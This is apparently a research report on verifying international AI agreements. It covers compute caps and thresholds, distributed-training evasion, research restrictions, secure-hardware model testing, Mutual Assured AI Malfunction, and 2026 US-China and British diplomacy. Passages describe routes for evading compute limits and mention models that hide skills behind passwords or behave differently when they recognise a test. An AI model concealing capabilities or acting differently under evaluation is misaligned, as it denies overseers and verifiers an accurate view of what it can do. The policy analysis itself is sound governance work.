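Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Two set absolute limits on processing speed, one at 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10^20 (about 100,000). If the limits applied to single sites, a state could check the higher one largely with its own satellites, but the lower one is about the size at which satellite searches stop being reliable.

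A cap on the size of a site slows training but doesn't rule out a large run. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, the 90-day run in the earlier example would take about two and a half years. The owner could also train one model across several connected sites, each within the cap. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Sevilla and Troynikov concluded in 2025 that such training is technically feasible, and gave the example of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Verifiers would therefore have to check the connections between sites, which they can't do from space.

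A national cap avoids that problem but requires a full inventory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe such an inventory in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft treaty, each state has 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It must register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Inspectors may watch the transfers. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

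Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. It would still be hard to enforce for clusters near the limit. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be registered on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of about 16 only in the second year, well after the treaty's deadline.

A register also lists only the chips that have been found. Outside estimates of a country's total stock are too imprecise to show that a modest number are missing, and chips that left the factory before monitoring began may never appear in the register. A state could also comply with the cap and still use all its chips for one dangerous model.

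### Thresholds that trigger notice or a ban

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations in a training run, whatever hardware performs them. Several governments have used one in domestic law. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, and California has special rules for developers of models above 10^26. An American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports at 10^26, or at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

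If crossing the threshold only requires notice, the developer can count the compute and its government can report the result. Scher and colleagues propose such an arrangement as an early stage before their full treaty. The United States and China would tell each other in advance about major training runs. Once a year they would also exchange confidential descriptions of their most consequential systems, covering purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres but not weights or algorithms. There would be no on-site inspections. The arrangement could build trust between states that mean to comply, but it would miss any run that a state chose not to mention, unless intelligence agencies found it.

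If the threshold triggers a ban, someone other than the developer has to measure the computation used in training. That takes all four checks in the RAND study, since a violator could understate a declared run, train secretly in a declared data centre or use a hidden one. Power meters give only a loose bound on the amount of computation, so verifiers would need the training code, the data and a way to repeat parts of the work on machines they trust.

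The parties also have to agree on how to count operations. Scher and colleagues use the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't lower its total by changing the numerical format. They count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training too.

The lowest threshold an agreement can enforce depends on its verification methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the paper's methods might suit a limit of 10^25 or more but would not necessarily catch a run just above 10^24, where Scher and colleagues set their ban. Supporters of a ban also disagree about where to set it, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared put the absolute limit on a training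 run anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A developer can evade a threshold without hiding anything. *Beyond Training* reports four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute on inference, which needs no extra training. *Beyond Training* suggests, as an illustration, that heavy use of inference might give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. Distillation can take even less training compute. The run estimated earlier from the alleged copying of Claude would take only about 10^22 FLOP.

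### A first filter or a measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for training compute thresholds in 2024. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. They did not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

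Sara Hooker argued the same year that training compute, which governments were relying on, was a poor proxy for risk. According to *Beyond Training*, she holds that the relationship between the two is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. A compute threshold also does not account for abilities that come from how people use a model after training.

How much Hooker's objection matters depends on what happens to a model that exceeds the compute threshold. If the model only has to be tested, the developer of a large but harmless model loses some time and money, whereas a ban would block a useful product. Under either rule, the threshold misses a small but dangerous model. Published models vary in efficiency, which supports Hooker, but compute predicts ability much better at the frontier, where most thresholds apply.

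Later replies mostly accept thresholds as a filter but not as a complete policy. Erben and colleagues proposed ways to define, measure and update the European threshold in 2025, but Heim co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent verdict on his case. Pistillo and colleagues also want capability tests and monitoring after release. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient and reviews 20 ways to govern models during use, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial service. But it rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. That is the case that matters between rivals, so for now controls on use can't replace limits on training in a treaty.

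### Why a fixed limit has to fall

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues,

compute needed after t years = compute needed today / 3^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. A limit just below 10^26 FLOP would prevent developers from reaching that ability at first, but two years later they could reach it with about a ninth of the permitted compute. The parties would have to cut the limit ninefold to restore its original effect. The table also gives the number of H100s that a 90-day run would need at 40% utilisation.

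| Years from now | FLOP for the same ability | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 |

After one year, the site is close to the smallest that satellites can find reliably. After four years, it stands out no more than an ordinary commercial building. Lowering the limit therefore works only if verifiers can also find ever smaller sites.

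Progress is also uneven. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such jump would leave the limit far too high before anyone had proposed changing it.

The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. Either country could therefore block a lower threshold that would hurt its own developers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability can hold indefinitely, and presents the time gained as a chance to prepare defences.

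### A halt to large training

The full treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so many developers would have to return to smaller runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, because 50 to 100 of them had exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025 and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public.

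Such a low limit requires constant supervision, because a violator could finish a prohibited run between two inspections. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in less than three hours. They want inspectors on site, along with cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. For a run that needs approval, the developer must submit its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they may later ask for copies of the partly trained model.

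*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and build a jointly checked data centre for analysing sensitive material. The forecast is more encouraging than it sounds because the researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

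Until such equipment exists, the draft treaty would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't establish what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this last resort makes control of known sites feasible. It is much easier to confirm that a machine has no power than to work out what it is computing. But shutting down chips would also cut off customers who use existing models, so governments would be reluctant to apply the rule widely. MIRI's *Summary* of the earlier paper by Scher and Thiergart suggests building chips that can run models but cannot train them. Today's inference chips would not be enough, since a determined state might still train models on them.

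Among declared facilities, military sites are the most likely place for a forbidden training run to go undetected. To make the treaty acceptable, Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on automatic methods there. A state that wanted to hide a run would therefore have good reason to use one of these sites.

### One false alarm a day

A halt means testing many innocent sites again and again, so even a very good test will produce a stream of accusations. Suppose verifiers run a test once a day at 1,000 innocent sites, and that it has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Then

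1,000 sites × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day

A figure of 1,000 sites is realistic, since the world may have about that many data centres above 10 MW. The draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) per country per year. If all 1,000 sites were in one country, false alarms would use up its yearly quota in less than three weeks.

Verifiers therefore need a second line of evidence before they send inspectors. If a second, independent test wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, both tests will flag the same innocent site on the same day only about once in 100 days. Requiring both tests also lowers the chance of catching a real violation. If each test catches 90% of violators, both will flag only 81% of them.

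The calculation depends on the two tests making different mistakes. Two classifiers that use power data might misclassify the same overnight batch of inference, in which case the second would add little. Repeating some of the declared work or interviewing staff would be a better check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive measurement, a temporary pause of the cluster and finally partial penalties.

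Getting into a suspected site may be harder than deciding which one to visit. Under the draft, the whole Executive Council must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right of refusal, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used its challenge inspection procedure.

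### Training spread over many small sites

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. One unregistered cluster is therefore nearly useless for forbidden training. Several are more useful because they can work together over an ordinary internet connection, with each training its own copy of a model and exchanging results only occasionally.

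*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also from MIRI, simulated a developer who keeps every site at or below the 16-chip limit and has at most two years to train a model. The hardware to reach 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.6 million and fitted into two sites. Reaching 10^25 took 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 took 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. These totals allow for the computation wasted when the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. But small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer must train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. At 10^26, the result would be only about as good as an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 in a single data centre.

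The lower figures are more reliable because developers have already trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, and it is not much smaller than the model in the two-site scenario. Nobody has tried training across close to 4,706 sites.

A developer could also rent the small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Cloud companies might notice the traffic between the parts if they shared information with each other, but there may be little traffic to notice. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

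In response, MIRI has changed the draft treaty to require registration of clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, even if their computing power is below the limit. The cheapest secret networks often used older chips with a lot of memory for their speed, and the new rule excludes those. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. But 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which does not exceed the new limit, so the two-site route to 10^24 remains open.

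The other remedies have the same weakness. MIRI expects that a large secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that someone would report it or an inspection of one site would lead to the rest. This argument is persuasive for a huge network but much less so for two rooms and a few loyal staff. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the limit to eight H100s, but clusters of that size are even harder to find.

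Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest sceptic, raises a more basic objection. He calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require control of the whole computing infrastructure. At present, this overstates the difficulty for the largest runs. In the simulation, a hundred times as much compute costs about 2,400 times as much money, and a violator would have to keep thousands of sites secret. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and the violator could then manage with two sites. Mueller's objection will get stronger unless the improvement in methods slows.

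### Restricting research as well as training

For this reason the draft treaty restricts research too. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose models, techniques for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the rest would be illegal. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. These restrictions are probably the most controversial part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues themselves say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

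Verifying restrictions on AI research would take evidence about people, ideas and code, because monitoring hardware would reveal so little. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed fewer than eight H100s. Clusters need registration only if they have at least 16, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the clusters with fewer than eight. Some research would still be visible, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips.

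The number of people involved is more manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. Verifiers could interview these people, track their job changes, place auditors in their laboratories and reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

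Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready for use. One is to have an AI system read a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the system. Another is to test new models for gains in ability that approved methods can't explain. This would require measuring capability, a difficulty that limits on compute were supposed to avoid.

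If AI systems take over most of the research, these agreements could become harder to verify, because counting and interviewing scientists will reveal less and a copy of a small model is much easier to hide than a person.

A ban might still slow progress a good deal even if it didn't catch everyone. Scher guesses that work on frontier methods would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level once it was illegal, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, at 10% the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about a tenth each year instead of two thirds, and a fixed compute limit would stay effective far longer. But his guess depends on people being afraid of prosecution, and that fear would not deter scientists working in secret on their own government's orders.

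## Agreements that limit capabilities, and deterrence by threatened sabotage

Because a fixed compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, states could instead limit what models can do. They could ban any model with a specified dangerous capability, test each other's models jointly before deployment, or test their own models and exchange the results. Exchanging results would be the easiest to start, but Scher and Thiergart think self-reported scores give very little confidence on their own. They consider outside tests a more direct measure of progress than compute, and think such tests could reduce the pressure to race by showing that both sides are keeping a promise to move slowly.

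A ban also needs a limit that testers can measure. A rule against models that "can break into company networks" is too vague until the parties agree on the network, the tools, the budget and the success rate. Suppose a treaty used the British simulation "The Last Ones" and banned any model that completes it in at least 10% of runs, with 100 million tokens per run. A model with a success rate of exactly 10% would have a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row (0.9^10), and inspectors would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But a lawful model with a true success rate of 2% would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 runs, so one success would not prove a violation. Kimi K3, which succeeded in one run out of ten, could be above or below the limit. The rival might also raise a lawful model's success rate above the limit later, with a larger budget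 or better agent software.

### Testing the right model without leaking secrets

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a joint test. The tested model must be the one the owner actually trained or uses. Neither side may learn the other's secrets, including the owner's weights and the tester's questions. The test must also measure what the agreement is about.

Secure hardware could confirm which model is being tested while keeping its weights and the test questions secret. The main tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data inside from both. The owner loads the weights, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The chip also computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights and the code that runs them, and signs it with a private key stored on the chip. An inspector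 can compare this hash with one from the chips that serve the model to users. To link the model to a declared training run, the inspector can repeat parts of the run and check that the run leads to weights with the same hash.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but estimated that a way to prove the model's identity was one to four years from being ready. Nvidia's protected mode for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about 2,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips. Nvidia also did not design the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a state that keeps the chips in its own building has plenty of time to attempt them. If it extracted the private key, it could sign a false hash for any model.

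Changing a single weight also changes the hash, and developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of successive versions, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. This offers limited protection, because a slight change can restore a hidden skill. In the experiments with password-locked models, training on one correct example was often enough to do so.

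Secure hardware can show that a particular model failed a test, but not that it would still have failed with better prompting or more training. More thorough tests are also harder to run in a protected environment. A tester who fine-tunes a model or studies its activations usually chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, and both sides would have to approve each new program. Inspectors would have more freedom in a data centre that both sides trusted, but might find it harder to confirm that they had the right model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two sides could jointly build an AI system to carry out the tests, if they could make it competent and hard to corrupt. They warn that it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full capability of a sufficiently advanced model.

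### Models that the owner doesn't submit

A state could submit a weak model for testing and secretly keep a stronger one. An agreement that covered only released models would allow this, even though a government can use an unreleased model for hacking or weapons research just as well as a public one. Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence services look for signs that a rival is using far more capable models than the one it submitted. They think widespread use in the economy or the armed forces might be easy to notice, but use in AI research or hacking might not be.

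To verify a limit on capabilities, the parties need a complete list of models, including those kept inside the laboratory. To check the list, verifiers would have to account for the rival's chips, match each large training run to a model, and test that model. A capability limit therefore requires most of the hardware checks that a compute limit needs, plus model testing. Even then, a state could produce a forbidden model by distillation or a little post-training, which may use too little compute for these checks to detect.

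### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect states to rely on threats of sabotage instead, among them Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a moratorium that begins when tests find a hazardous ability. They argue that armed forces want those abilities, and that without verification each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

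The argument is that a state racing for sole control of superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it will either lose control of the system or be able to dominate them with it. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it nears completion, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI superpowers. They think a state could not easily protect its project, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, would cost far more, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time and a reason to adopt verification.

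The table follows their escalation ladder. The last column is not from their paper but follows from the kind of attack.

| Step | Examples | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking staff phones | Which companies and people matter |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting data or weights, making chips fail more often | When the run takes place and how to get into its systems |
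| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | Which sites the project depends on |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants | The same, and whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening assets unrelated to AI | That the project is dangerous enough to risk a war |

To take any step above espionage, a state also has to know what the target is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that merely serve consumers and to attack only destabilising projects. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The attacker also has to judge how close the project is to success and, afterwards, whether the sabotage worked.

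Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about how much states can see. They cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and test scores, which would mean that compute accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues found a link that strong only at the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is doubtful for smaller sites.

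### Can states see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold raised four objections in the AI Frontiers essay of August 2025. First, chips, compute and data centres are weak proxies for progress, because better algorithms, model designs and use of data may matter just as much, as the example of DeepSeek-R1 suggests. Second, observers may miss progress if a laboratory goes from a breakthrough to superintelligence within days. Third, spies have to cover at least a dozen American laboratories and several more in Europe. Fourth, spying can itself cause escalation. Botched missions nearly did so in the Cold War, and a target may assume that a spy has come to steal methods.

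Arnold fears that a state with poor information would attack early to avoid being too late. A simple calculation shows why. If a state compares only expected losses, an attack is worthwhile when

p × B > K

where p is the chance that the rival's project is really dangerous, B is the loss that an attack would prevent if it is, and K is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If B is ten times K, any chance above 10% is enough. Near that threshold, about nine attacks in ten would hit harmless projects. If B is a hundred times K, the threshold falls to 1%. The more a state fears superintelligence, the weaker the evidence on which it will act.

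MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage. A red line works only if a rival must cross it to reach its goal and the other side can define it clearly and detect the crossing. MIRI argues that fully automated research is a poor red line because it comes so late that there may be little time left to react. Laboratories also approach it gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. An earlier red line based on dangerous capabilities would be hard to monitor, because ordinary progress in programming also improves the skills needed for AI research, and even developers can't predict a new model's abilities well.

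MIRI argues that the plan is also circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs those inspections to detect.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can resume training from a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed both programmes. In the formula above, a short delay means a small B. If B is less than K, an attack isn't worthwhile even when the attacker is certain that the project is dangerous. So MAIM is vulnerable either way, because effective sabotage makes hasty attacks more tempting and ineffective sabotage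 makes the threat less credible.

### The reply to the critics

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered several critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, and an agreed escalation ladder might reduce the danger. But it doesn't address Arnold's point that states may misjudge a rival's progress, and a misjudgement has worse consequences for a state that is prepared to attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The invasion of Iraq is also a precedent for preventive action, and it was based partly on a misjudgement about what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for.

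They respond to the concern about speed by saying that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. If that is right, Arnold's objection is much weaker, but nobody can yet test the forecast. They suggest that if it is wrong, better transparency could support earlier red lines, which is close to what MIRI recommends.

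Their answer to the objection about dispersed work is stronger. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. This largely answers the objection for big training runs, but not for research on new methods, much of which needs only a few chips. They also point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI programmes and need little excuse to do it, so MAIM would add less espionage than Arnold implies. However, they don't address the risk that a state will use what it steals to speed up its own programme.

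Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit lies. The example shows that a vague red line can deter, but it doesn't answer MIRI's objection about monitoring, because it doesn't show that states could detect a violation of the red line proposed for AI. A power grid failure is obvious, whereas even METR's reviewers, with Anthropic's help, could only roughly estimate how fast the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less.

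Another criticism, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that the threat gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this criticism and reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to gain a few years, but it is a weaker claim than the original paper's, which was that a racing state must expect rivals to disable its project before it nears completion.

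They answer the charge of circularity by describing a gradual process in which states begin with their own spying and sabotage, and the resulting pressure gives them a reason to accept verification. That could happen, but inspections would also show a rival what to attack, so the usual conflict between transparency and security would be worse than under a treaty that ruled out sabotage.

On balance, the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is most credible against a large, slow project in a few conspicuous data centres. It is much less credible when it depends on judging what the models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes red lines on advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, which states could monitor earlier. MIRI accepts that these limits would delay some of the benefits of AI.

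### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a cooperative approach. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, much like the intelligence recursion in MAIM. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims, and the table adds the evidence a foreign government would need to check each one.

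| Aim | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Tests of internal models, monitoring records, trials of shutdown procedures | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Incident logs and a way to find unreported cases | Even an honest company can overlook incidents |
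| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Access to staff, documents and unreleased models | The most useful evidence may also help competitors |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Misuse tests and checks on how well developers protect weights | Nobody can recall published weights |

The four aims set no ceiling on capability or compute, so for now the Compact is closer to a code of conduct than to an arms-limitation agreement. Its closest equivalent to joint testing is independent checks. UK AISI has offered its expertise to other countries and plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. But the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s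 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So even inspectors with full access might be unable to confirm that a developer had met the first aim.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. That will be difficult to get, because when Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

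### American and Chinese talks on testing

The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss testing. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced talks on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former officials thought such talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress. In September the governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

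Bessent said that month that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) specifies that these are methods for testing before release, and that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Sharing methods requires less disclosure than joint testing, since neither side has to reveal a model or even a score. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Model tests could not verify that promise, because it concerns how armies make decisions.

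Shared methods could still help the two governments judge whether a test is informative. They could separately test the same open-weight model and compare their results, without revealing secret weights. In the joint nuclear experiment of 1988, American and Soviet instruments measured the same explosion, which allowed a similar comparison. Trump and Xi could discuss such a trial in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
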